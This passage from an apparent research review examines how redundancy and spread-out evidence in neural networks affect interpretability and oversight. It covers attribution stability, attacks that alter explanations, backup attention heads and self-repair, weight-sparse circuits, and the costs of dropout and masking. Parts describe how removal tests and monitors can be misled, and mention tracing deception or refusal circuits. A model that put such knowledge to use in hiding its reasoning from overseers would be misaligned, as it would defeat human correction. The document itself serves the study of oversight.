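The evidence that subset size is informative is stronger within a single network. Photos that a network misclassified had smaller subsets than those it classified correctly, even though it was less confident about them and lower confidence normally makes subsets larger. An unusually small subset could therefore be a useful sign that a prediction should be checked. A large subset doesn't show that a prediction is sound, because it could consist entirely of shortcuts, such as the pneumonia detector's metal token and the scanner's brightness.

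### Attributions with proved stability

An explanation that names a few features is not much use if showing the model a little more of the input changes its answer. In an example from *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023), a vision transformer still classified a goldfish photo as "goldfish" when it saw only the quarter of the image that an attribution method had ranked highest. Adding one more patch changed the answer to "axolotl".

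They call an explanation stable if adding any other features from the same input leaves the prediction unchanged. Checking this directly is impractical because, with 16 of 64 patches selected, there are $2^{48}$, or about 280 trillion, ways to add the others. They therefore prove the weaker property that adding any $r$ or fewer features cannot change the prediction.

The proof requires a modified model, which averages class probabilities over many randomly masked copies of the input. Each mask keeps any given feature with probability $\lambda$. Adding a feature to the explanation affects only the copies whose masks keep it, a share $\lambda$ of the total, so it changes each class's average probability by at most $\lambda$. At worst the leading class loses $\lambda$ and the runner-up gains $\lambda$. If their probabilities are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the prediction is safe for up to

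$$r = \frac{p_A-p_B}{2\lambda}$$

added features, rounded down. Randomized ablation relies on much the same reasoning to defend against altered pixels.

With $\lambda = 1/8$ and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, for example, the guarantee covers two added patches. Since the lead can't exceed 1, the guarantee can never cover more than $1/(2\lambda)$ patches, which is four here. This requires very heavy masking, with an average of only two patches from a 16-patch explanation left in each copy.

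Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on masked inputs, but accuracy still fell as masking increased, most sharply for ResNet50 and less for two transformers. The guarantees were also very conservative. When the researchers searched for additions to an explanation that would change the prediction, they often found none, even when the additions could cover up to half the input.

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for heavy masking by using a less strict measure, the share of possible additions of up to $r$ features that leave the prediction unchanged. They estimate this stability rate by testing random additions. With 150 samples, the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the true rate with at least 90% probability, regardless of the model or input size. The method works without changing the model and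 gives informative results for far larger additions than the older one could cover.

Masking is still a useful optional addition, since keeping each feature with a probability of at least one half generally improved stability while preserving most of the accuracy. The transformers again coped better than the other networks. Jin and colleagues attribute this to random masking in the transformers' training, which would fit the argument for training with deletions, but they didn't test that explanation.

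An explanation can have a high stability rate even if it omits the one feature an overseer is looking for. In Jin and colleagues' image tests, an explanation contained 49 of 196 patches. Suppose one of the other 147 always changes the answer when added and the rest never do. The stability rate for adding at most one patch is then 99.3%, and 150 random samples have a 36% chance of never including that patch. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical guarantee may be insufficient when the stakes are high.

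Neither kind of guarantee identifies the model's actual reason. If all ten sensors in the equally weighted alarm report a fault, any one of them is a perfectly stable explanation, because adding the others only raises the score. Stability also doesn't make a reason legitimate, and neither does a guarantee against altered pixels.

### When an attack changes the explanation

An attacker can also make small changes across many input features that alter the explanation of a prediction but not the prediction itself. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, average attributions over many slightly noisy copies of an input. They prove a minimum similarity between the averages before and after any attack of limited size. The method doesn't require changing how the model is trained.

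Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, change the training instead, by taking larger training steps rather than deleting inputs. Larger steps tend to make the model's gradients vary less between similar inputs. The paper's sensitivity score measures how far an attack can change an attribution map without changing the output much, from 0 for no change to about 2 for a complete reversal. For gradient-based attributions on a small image dataset, larger steps reduced ResNet50's score from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised its accuracy from 77% to 83%. For a vision transformer, the score fell from 0.11 to 0.07.

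These gains often did not carry over to attributions based on attention, the weights that determine how much a transformer draws on each token. In a standard transformer, a function called softmax makes these weights add up to 1. Larger training steps allow the weights to concentrate on fewer tokens, and an attack can then shift them further. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that forcing the weights to stay closer to equal reduces how far an attack can shift them. When they replaced softmax with some functions that don't fix the total, larger steps could make attention maps more robust too.

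The networks were all trained from scratch on small datasets, so large pretrained models may behave differently. Even so, if one type of attribution passes a robustness test, an overseer can't assume that the model's explanations are trustworthy in general.

### Which oversight tasks benefit

Training with deletions mainly helps people check a model's reasons. It makes removal tests on ordinary image networks much more informative, but an overseer still has to judge whether the reasons those tests reveal are good. None of these experiments measured whether people who used such tests were better at spotting a shortcut.

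The benefit for predicting behaviour is smaller. A model trained with deletions responds more sensibly when part of its input is missing, and a stability rate estimates how often its answer will stay the same when more of the input is revealed. Neither helps much with predicting how the model will respond to data from a new hospital or a different kind of photo.

The experiments didn't test correction. A removal test might show that the pneumonia detector uses the metal token, but the overseer would still have to retrain the model and check that it hadn't switched to another shortcut. To make that check reliable, the overseer should train the model with the same kinds of deletion used in testing, including the removal of whole groups of cues that share a cause.

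## Can people and analysis tools follow a decision that rests on many reasons?

Even when removal tests work well, an overseer still has to interpret the results, which may get harder as a decision rests on more reasons. Researchers have studied this problem in two separate ways, by showing people models with more or fewer features and by examining the internal parts of networks.

### Two features or eight

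In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some saw a model that used two features, number of bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only its predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and all eight features of each. The two models gave the same rounded price for all but one apartment, so almost the only difference between the groups was how the researchers presented the model.

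The first experiment had 1,250 participants, with about 250 for each version of the model and 252 with no model. For each of 12 apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, even compared with those who saw no weights. That last comparison wasn't planned, but the result was the same in the second experiment.

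The final two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model overpriced them because it valued each bathroom separately, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. A person who understood the model should have been able to spot this, but people who could see the weights corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less than people who couldn't. The number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistake.

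The second experiment, with 750 people, repeated the first with prices cut to a tenth and got very similar results. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they heard about the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model, and some got a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the price, but this effect essentially disappeared among those who got the warning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the apartment.

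So having fewer visible features helped people predict the model but did not help them catch its mistakes. People who can predict a model may even judge its output less independently. In a pilot study, people who had seen the two-feature model's weights made estimates closer to its predictions, even before they had seen those predictions.

These experiments are a more limited test of spread evidence than they seem. To keep the models similar, the researchers gave bathrooms and floor area the same weights in both models, then fitted the weights of the other six features. The eight-feature model may therefore have relied on those two features nearly as much as the two-feature model did. The experiments tested how many numbers people can take in, but not whether they can follow a decision that would stay the same if any one feature were removed. The participants were also laypeople with a few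 minutes per model. The researchers, who had more time, used the visible weights to work out which apartments the model would get wrong.

How hard a model is to follow probably depends on the arithmetic as well as the number of features. *Interpretable Machine Learning* put the limit at about seven items, but *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) also describes studies that count the operations a person must do in their head, and finds that models get harder to interpret as that count rises. By this measure, the equally weighted alarm is quite easy to follow despite its ten sensors, since a person only has to count how many report a fault. Eight features, each with a different weight in dollars, are much harder to follow.

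### Longer explanations and over-reliance

Newer studies mostly compare kinds of explanation, so they give only indirect evidence about the number of reasons. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online participants on decisions about tutoring, sometimes showing them wrong suggestions from an AI system. Written reasoning made people significantly more likely to accept the wrong suggestions, while highlighting within the text had no significant effect. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their logic or accuracy.

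However, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that explanations improved people's performance and understanding when they worked with Bayesian optimisation, a method that suggests which settings to try next. The explanations did not make the task feel more demanding, and their format made no significant difference.

If a model has ten reasons for a decision, listing them all may make people trust it more without making them more careful. There is better evidence for giving a short warning when an input is unusual, at least in tasks involving apartments.

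### Why removing one part can mislead

Analysis tools can handle eight numbers, but redundancy causes a different problem. Many tools look for a circuit, the set of a network's parts that performs a task, by removing parts and measuring how the output changes.

Suppose a network has two parts, A and B, and normally outputs 1. The effect of removing them depends on how the network combines them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three cases, which it calls OR, AND and ADDER gates. The table shows how far the output falls in each case.

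| How the parts combine | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are necessary (AND) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each supplies half (ADDER) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the OR case, as with the ten equally weighted sensors, each part seems unimportant when tested alone, so an analyst who discarded every part that seemed unimportant would discard both parts of the OR gate. The paper finds that OR gates in language models typically connect backup paths for the same function.

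Testing parts together solves this in principle, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens. They form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

The OR case also covers two situations. In the first, both parts are always active, and either one is enough to produce the output. In the second, B is dormant until A fails. An analyst can see both parts respond to the input in the first situation, but can't see the dormant backup in the second until A fails.

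### Self-repair in language models

Language models behave this way without being trained to. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They removed one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with what it produced on a different prompt. Then they compared the damage with the layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the model's preferred answer.

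For most layers, removing the layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would cause, even though later layers also use its output. Sometimes a later attention layer increased its contribution, and some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it by less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

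Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation for single attention heads in several families of models, on ordinary text. They measure it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{change in the answer's score} - \text{change in the head's direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5) = 0.3$. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the rest of the network overcompensated, so the model did better without the head.

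When an attention head is removed, part of the compensation comes from rescaling rather than from backup components. Before producing its answer, a language model rescales its final activation to a standard size. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the network's makes the activation smaller, so the rescaling magnifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this replaces about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They also found individual neurons that normally counteract a head's effect, and do so less when the head is removed.

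They don't think self-repair ruins circuit analysis. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so an analyst can greatly underestimate a head's importance and still classify it correctly as important or unimportant. Mistakes are likely in borderline cases.

### Does dropout cause it?

Self-repair doesn't require dropout, because McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without any form of dropout. Dropout does train later layers to cope with missing features, and the researchers who first described backup heads, in GPT-2 small, suggested it as the cause. It may still make self-repair stronger, but McGrath and colleagues didn't test this by comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without it.

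A related finding is weak evidence for the opposite. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer partly cancels what the previous layer has just written, even when nothing is missing from the model. The two exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi. The researchers suggest that dropout in their designs might explain the difference, but they didn't test this by training models.

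Rushing and Nanda offer another explanation, which they call speculative. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head takes over. As evidence, they gave GPT-2's backup heads the input that the main heads normally receive, and the backups started doing the main heads' job.

### Finding the backups

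Those heads in GPT-2 small are the best-documented case of redundancy inside a language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads copy the right name to the output. Removing all three changes the right name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added up.

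Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use this pattern to find backups. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a set of main parts, such as the three heads.
2. Remove each remaining part on its own and measure the effect.
3. Remove the main set, then remove each remaining part again and measure its effect in the damaged model.
4. Rank the parts by how much their effect has grown.

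In the OR example, removing B has no effect while A is present and an effect of 1 when A is gone, so B's score is 1. An irrelevant part has no effect either time and scores 0. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of parts, because the method doesn't try every combination.

The second set of removals is necessary. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed alone. In that case, no score based on these measures can tell them apart.

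In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a true backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers removed three other heads that did similar damage, the ranking no longer found the backups, so the method wasn't just picking up general disruption. Adding the heads it found to the known circuit cut a measure of the circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. The method also beat random choices of heads in all eight other models tested.

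The main limitation is that the analyst has to know a circuit's main parts before searching for its backups. If the analyst has identified the wrong parts, the search starts from the wrong place.

### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the claim that backups are dormant. They point out that removing a part tests only one setting, so it can't show whether another part switches on suddenly or was responding all along. They varied the signal gradually instead.

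They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of true and false statements. In each model, one or two neurons supplied more than half of its preference for the right verdict, which is remarkably concentrated. The researchers adjusted the signal in these neurons with a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. They found that another part's contribution to the verdict roughly follows a straight line:

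$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

Suppose $a = 1$ and $\gamma = -3$. The part normally contributes −2, so it opposes the verdict. It contributes +1 when the main signal is removed and +4 when the signal is reversed. An analyst who compared only the first two settings would think a backup had switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight. Of the 81 parts they tested, 68 reliably responded to the dose, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at two others with a typical error of 9% of the response's range.

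They also tested the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads they could reach followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. This suggests that many supposed backups can be seen in an intact model by varying the main signal instead of deleting it. The result is compatible with Gong and colleagues' proof, which shows that dormant backups are possible but not how common they are.

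This distinction matters for spread evidence because a model that keeps its answer after losing one of its parts may have had a second good reason for that answer, or may only have stopped suppressing the first. The fail-closed refusal tests are ambiguous in the same way, although the researchers had explicitly trained those models to refuse without the missing directions.

Some behaviours have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuits that four models use to represent whether something is alive. It removed each main circuit, searched again with the same method, and found almost nothing that could replace that circuit. The paper adds that this doesn't rule out a backup spread over many more connections, which would be the hardest kind to interpret.

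### Diffused redundancy

Redundancy can be spread widely in image networks. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Vedant Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) picked a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons in the last internal layer of a ResNet-50. When sorting CIFAR-10 photos, a simple linear classifier trained on those neurons came within 5% of the accuracy of one trained on the whole layer. Different random selections did about equally well, so the information wasn't confined to any particular group of neurons.

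How much of the layer is redundant depends on the task, and tasks that require finer distinctions need more neurons. The researchers could discard about 90% of the neurons and keep 90% of the full layer's performance on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. For the same performance, they could discard only half on a similar dataset with 100 categories and a fifth on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower.

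Nanda and colleagues trained networks with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 and found that the rate made almost no difference to this redundancy, although dropout on hidden units should increase it. The width of the layer mattered much more, and a network with only eight neurons in that layer needed nearly all of them.

Adversarial training also increased the redundancy, although it appears to make networks rely on fewer input features. Both can be true if the network keeps fewer features but stores each one in more places, as in a pneumonia detector with ten units for the same metal token.

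With this sort of redundancy, a monitor could detect a concept from almost any set of a few hundred neurons, but someone who wanted to remove the concept would have to change nearly the whole layer. As in remove-and-retrain, though, the researchers trained a new classifier for each selection of neurons, so their results don't show whether the network itself would still make the same decision without 80% of the layer.

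An attention head's importance also can't be judged by how easy it is to interpret. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes a translation model that kept 92% of its performance with 17% of its heads. Some heads with clear patterns were dispensable, and some critical heads were hard to interpret.

### Training for sparse circuits

The opposite approach is to remove redundancy during training. Gao and colleagues did this by keeping only the largest weights after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. The circuits in their weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in normal models.

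One of the resulting circuits selects a single or a double quotation mark to close a piece of Python text. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes the two kinds, and an attention head carries the result to the end of the text. The researchers needed about a day to work out each circuit they studied this way.

Removal tests also give much clearer results in these models. When the researchers froze everything outside a circuit at its average value, the model could still do the task. When they instead deleted the few nodes in the circuit, performance collapsed, which would not have happened if the network had a good backup elsewhere. Freezing a part at its average is a fairly lenient test, though. A stricter test replaces the part's value with any value it takes on ordinary text, and the circuits did much worse on this test in early experiments.

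Later work extended the result from circuits to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which was not true of the normal models tested.

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a normal model of similar ability. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. But Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to be as efficient as normal ones, partly because today's chips are built to multiply dense matrices. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described the extra computation as substantial.

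They therefore tried training a sparse model as a readable counterpart to a normal one, with learned translations between the two at every layer. Changing the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model and translating that change across made the normal model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on punctuation at the end of a line, worked less well. They suggest that, if the approach scales, developers could build a sparse counterpart for one important behaviour, such as refusal or deception, rather than for the whole model.

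### Can a model be both redundant and readable?

Supporters of spreading can reply that ten named features are much easier to follow than two thousand unnamed neurons. A decision could rest on several reasons, each of which a person understands, and still stand if any one of them were removed. Sec-SVM comes close because it puts fairly even weights on recognisable properties of an app, but it is a linear model, and there are only partial examples inside neural networks.

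An appendix to the weight-sparse work describes a component that is both redundant and legible. In the circuit that counts open brackets, layer 2 uses an average to compute how deeply a list is nested, and layer 3 writes a very similar signal to the same place. The researchers could read both signals. When they replaced layer 3's signal with a rescaled copy of layer 2's, the model's loss rose by less than a fifth as much as when they deleted it. But this redundancy gives little protection, because one of layer 3's heads repeats essentially the same calculation and another copies layer 2's result. A very long list that dilutes layer 2's average should dilute layer 3's as well. The researchers removed layer 3 from their description to keep it simple, which illustrates how redundancy makes a circuit harder to describe readably.

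GPT-2's name-copying heads are a better example because researchers know what the main heads and the backups do. But learning this took years of work on one small model and one kind of sentence, and as of 2026 researchers still disagree about whether the backups were dormant or working against the main heads all along.

A designer might avoid this by deciding in advance where the redundancy goes. Feature partition aggregation does this for inputs, so an overseer can read the votes and knows which features could have influenced each one. This is harder to arrange inside a single network. Nanda and colleagues tested networks trained so that the first 8 of the 2,048 neurons in a layer would be enough to do the task, as would the first 16, the first 32 and so on. Those groups worked, but so did random selections from across the layer. The training had added redundancy in the chosen groups without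 removing it from the rest of the layer.

None of these experiments trained a network to have several readable routes to the same decision and then tested both properties. In a convincing test, researchers would block each route in turn, check that the others still produce the decision, and search for unplanned routes. People who had studied the routes would also try to predict which inputs would defeat each one, as the researchers did for the long list of brackets.

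## What does spreading cost in accuracy, capability and computation?

Besides making a model harder to read, spreading evidence can make it less accurate, because the model may give too little weight to a cue that is decisive on its own. It can also make the model less capable by using up capacity, its limited room for storing knowledge, on duplicates. Training or running the model may also take more computation. These problems arise in different circumstances, so a method can avoid one and still have another.

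### When one fact should settle the matter

Suppose a program approves units of donated blood for patients. It should never approve group A blood for a group O patient, however fresh the blood is or however badly the patient needs it. But suppose it uses ten yes/no cues, including blood group, and scores each +1 or −1. If the other nine are favourable, the total is $9 - 1 = 8$, and the program approves a transfusion that could kill the patient. Raising the threshold so that any single bad cue blocks approval would prevent this, but then slightly old blood would block it too.

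With the threshold at zero, one yes/no cue can override all the others combined only if its weight is larger than the sum of theirs. The sizes of all $d$ weights then add up to less than twice the largest, so the evenness score $E$ is below $2/d$, or 0.2 for ten cues. Any cap that forces $E$ above this level therefore prevents a single cue from overriding the rest.

A cap is a mistake here because the other nine cues carry no information about whether the blood is compatible, so they won't reveal a mislabeled sample. It makes more sense to test a second sample, which adds redundancy to the decisive measurement, and to apply the result as a separate rule outside the weighted sum.

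In the ten-sensor alarm, the weaker cues do bear on the same question, so the case for a cap depends on how often the strong cue fails. Let $L$ be the accuracy that the cap loses in normal cases, $G$ the accuracy it gains when the cue fails, and $q$ the share of cases in which it fails. The cap raises overall accuracy if $qG > (1-q)L$, or

$$q > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

For weights of 3 to 1, $L$ is 5.8 points and $G$ is 35.7, which gives the 14% break-even point mentioned earlier. Equal weights are worthwhile only if tampering affects more than 22% of cases. If the strong sensor fails once in a thousand cases, neither cap is worthwhile unless errors under tampering are far more harmful than ordinary ones.

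### Learning to distrust a decisive word

Language models provide some measurements of this cost. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, studied a training method that swaps 15% of the input tokens for random ones and still asks the model to predict the original next token. A model trained this way has a reason to doubt every token it sees. In a simple source where each token depends only on the one before it, the best prediction after seeing token $c$ is

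$$Q_c = \alpha_c P_c + (1-\alpha_c)\,\pi$$

Here $P_c$ is the true distribution of tokens that follow $c$, $\pi$ is how often each token occurs overall, and $\alpha_c$ is the probability that $c$ is genuine.

For example, suppose $\alpha_c$ is 0.85 and a token follows $c$ 99% of the time but makes up only 0.1% of the text. The model learns to give that token a probability of 84% instead of 99%. Its loss on the token, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, rises from 0.01 to 0.17. If seeing $c$ had raised the token's probability only from 4% to 5%, the loss would have risen by 0.03. Discounting a cue therefore raises the loss most when that cue alone nearly determines the next token.

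Shin and Kim trained a model with about 270 million parameters on artificial sources of this kind, with up to 66 passes over 2 million tokens. By the end of training, replacement had raised the loss by 0.23 on the most predictable source. As the sources became less predictable, the harm turned into a benefit, with replacement lowering the loss by up to 3.35. On ten real collections of text, the only clear harm by the end of training was on census records written in a fixed template, where the loss rose by 0.06. That is reassuring about ordinary prose, but an average over millions of tokens could hide cases where the model gives too little weight to a rare decisive word such as "not".

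Unlike replacing tokens, masking them doesn't have to create this distrust, because a mask is easy to recognise and every visible token is genuine. In *Mask-Enhanced Autoregressive Prediction*, Zhuang, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens and masked 15% of the input. With the most training tokens, masking raised accuracy at finding one fact hidden in a long text from 87.1% to 98.2%, and the average score on seven standard benchmarks from 46.2 to 47.8.

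They attribute the improvement to attention that concentrates on fewer tokens. If they are right, deleting inputs during training can make a language model rely more on one decisive fact. Input dropout has the opposite effect in a linear model, where it spreads weight across duplicate features.

### Dropout in a single pass

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. When developers have plenty of text, the model may see each passage only once, so it has little opportunity to overfit (learn details of the training text that don't carry over to new text). *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) tested whether dropout still helps in this situation, using dropout that deleted internal features rather than input tokens.

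They pretrained BERT-base, a model that fills in missing words, on 10 billion tokens of web text with either no dropout or a dropout rate of 10%. They also pretrained two Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token, using either no dropout or a rate of 30%. In another version, they used dropout for only the first 35% of training, because earlier research had suggested this could help models learn.

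The models without dropout had the lowest loss on new text. The Pythia models trained without it were also better at grammar, measured by whether a model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. BERT without dropout was better at answering questions after further training, and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout only early in training was also worse than not using it. On the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 15% reduced performance less than a rate of 30%.

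Dropout may have produced these results by forcing models to use capacity on duplicates. The noise it adds to every training step could also explain them, since the 1.4-billion-parameter model learned more slowly and less stably with dropout. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Duplicate facts and editing

Liu and colleagues also tested how easily they could change facts in the BERT models. They took facts such as each country's capital, shuffled the answers, and edited the models to give the new ones. They then tested each edit on phrasings they had not used for editing.

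One editing method, MEND, converts a training gradient into a weight change meant to alter one fact without affecting unrelated ones. With enough pretraining, it succeeded more often on models trained without dropout, a statistically significant difference. The other method, ReFT, adjusts some of the model's activations instead of its weights, and it worked about equally well with and without dropout.

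The researchers suspect that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact. If so, an overseer's correction could change one copy and leave another to produce the old answer when someone phrases the question differently. However, the researchers didn't look for the copies, and they describe the models without dropout as only slightly more editable. A different editing method might also avoid the problem.

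Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) later measured something closer to redundancy in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*. They trained mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. After training, they switched off one expert at a time and measured how much the loss rose. In models that use about 200 million parameters per token, dropout consistently made this increase smaller.

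An expert may be easy to remove because other experts hold some of the same knowledge, or because it does little. High dropout rates made the models worse when the training text was repeated only a few times, but much better when it was repeated many times.

### When the same text has to be repeated

In specialised fields, and increasingly in general, developers have more computing power than they can use on new text. They then train on the same text many times, and overfitting becomes the main problem. Jha and colleagues held the total amount of training fixed and varied how much of the text was new. A mixture-of-experts model that used 80 million parameters per token had a loss on web text of 4.53 when all the training text was new and 6.04 when it saw a smaller set 32 times.

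Diffusion language models handle repeated training data unusually well. They learn to restore randomly masked tokens anywhere in a passage, instead of predicting each token from the ones before it. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested which part of this training method matters in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*. A diffusion model averaged 48.08 over six benchmarks, compared with 46.83 for an ordinary next-token model. A next-token model trained with randomly masked inputs averaged 47.98, so masking explained more than nine-tenths of the difference.

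Two studies from 2026 then measured token masking in ordinary next-token models:

| Study | Model size | Distinct training tokens | Result without and with the method | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, masking | 600 million | 3 billion | Average score 46.83 → 47.98 | None (120 passes in both cases) |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, masking 15% | 150 million | 75 million | Lowest loss 4.015 → 3.910 | Best after 28 passes instead of 16 |
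| The same study, replacing 15% | 150 million | 75 million | Lowest loss 4.015 → 3.841 | Best after 28 passes instead of 16 |
| Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, masking as an extra task | 1.4 billion | 100 million | Loss 3.347 → 3.317 | Two runs of each batch through the model instead of one |

A model with a loss of 4.015 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 55 equally likely tokens. Losses of 3.910 and 3.841 correspond to about 50 and 47 tokens. Chen and colleagues think replacement works better than masking because a mask shows the model where a token is missing, while the model has to detect a wrong token from its context. The difference is like that between a dead sensor and one that an attacker has forced to give a wrong reading. They tested the models only on intact text, so their results don't show whether replacement made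 the models more robust to altered words.

Xu and colleagues used a different design, in which the model predicts every next token twice, once from the intact text and once from a masked copy:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on intact text} + \lambda \cdot \text{loss on masked text}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.4 and masked a random share of each passage's tokens, between 0 and 50%. The gain grew with model size, from about 0.006 at 72 million parameters to 0.03 at 1.4 billion. They estimate that, with 200 to 400 million distinct tokens, the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 55.3%, but random guessing gets 50%, so this is weak evidence of a new ability. The other benchmarks changed much less.

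Their baseline was also unusually strong. Weight decay steadily shrinks a model's weights during training. Increasing it and tuning the other settings lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42, and masking then lowered it by only another 0.02. Chen and colleagues used much weaker weight decay, so increasing it might have given them some of the same benefit without altering any tokens. Similarly, when Gao and colleagues deleted internal features instead of input tokens, the average score rose to 51.30, well above the diffusion model's.

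These masking and replacement experiments measured loss and benchmark scores. None tested whether the models' evidence became more spread out, for example by counting how many words someone would have to change to alter an answer. The gains show that training on corrupted input can reduce overfitting, but they aren't evidence of redundancy.

### Why the effect changes sign

Dropout lowers a model's ability after a single pass over the training data but raises it after many passes. Having to learn from damaged inputs or features hinders the model from the start, while dropout's benefit, less overfitting, can't appear until there is overfitting to reduce.

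Shin and Kim separated the two effects on their artificial sources, where they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. With abundant data, replacement raised the loss by 0.02 to 0.05. With repeated data, it removed about 60% of the rise in loss that overfitting caused on the less predictable sources. However, the models trained with replacement could reproduce more 50-token passages of their training data word for word than those trained without it.

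They then trained models with 336 million parameters on 7.4 million tokens of Korean or Japanese web text. The table shows how much replacement reduced the lowest loss, so a negative number means replacement made the loss worse.

| Passes over the text | Korean | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 4 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| 5 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| 6 | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| 8 | +0.17 | +0.10 |

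The results in the middle of the table are within the variation between runs, but the harm at two passes is statistically significant in both languages, as is the benefit at eight passes in Japanese. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports the same pattern for a milder change, splitting words into tokens differently each time they appear. In models with 45 million parameters, this raised the loss after one or four passes and lowered it after eight or sixteen.

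The number of passes over the training text at which corrupting the inputs starts to help varies between models. Jha and colleagues found that ordinary models could be trained on the same text about eight times with little damage, while mixture-of-experts models began to get worse at four. A developer can check by tracking the loss on new text. If it is still falling at the end of training, corrupting the inputs will probably do more harm than good.

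Most of the early harm from masking may be avoidable. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with almost no masking and increases it around when the model would begin to overfit. It also masks only tokens that the model already predicts confidently from context. These tokens add little information, so masking them is less likely to remove a decisive fact. In models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this method worked better than weight decay or ordinary dropout when specialised text was scarce.

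### Who pays for the computation

Some methods, such as input dropout and capped weights, add almost no computation to each training step. They use more computation overall because they need more steps, as in the studies that trained for 28 passes instead of 16.

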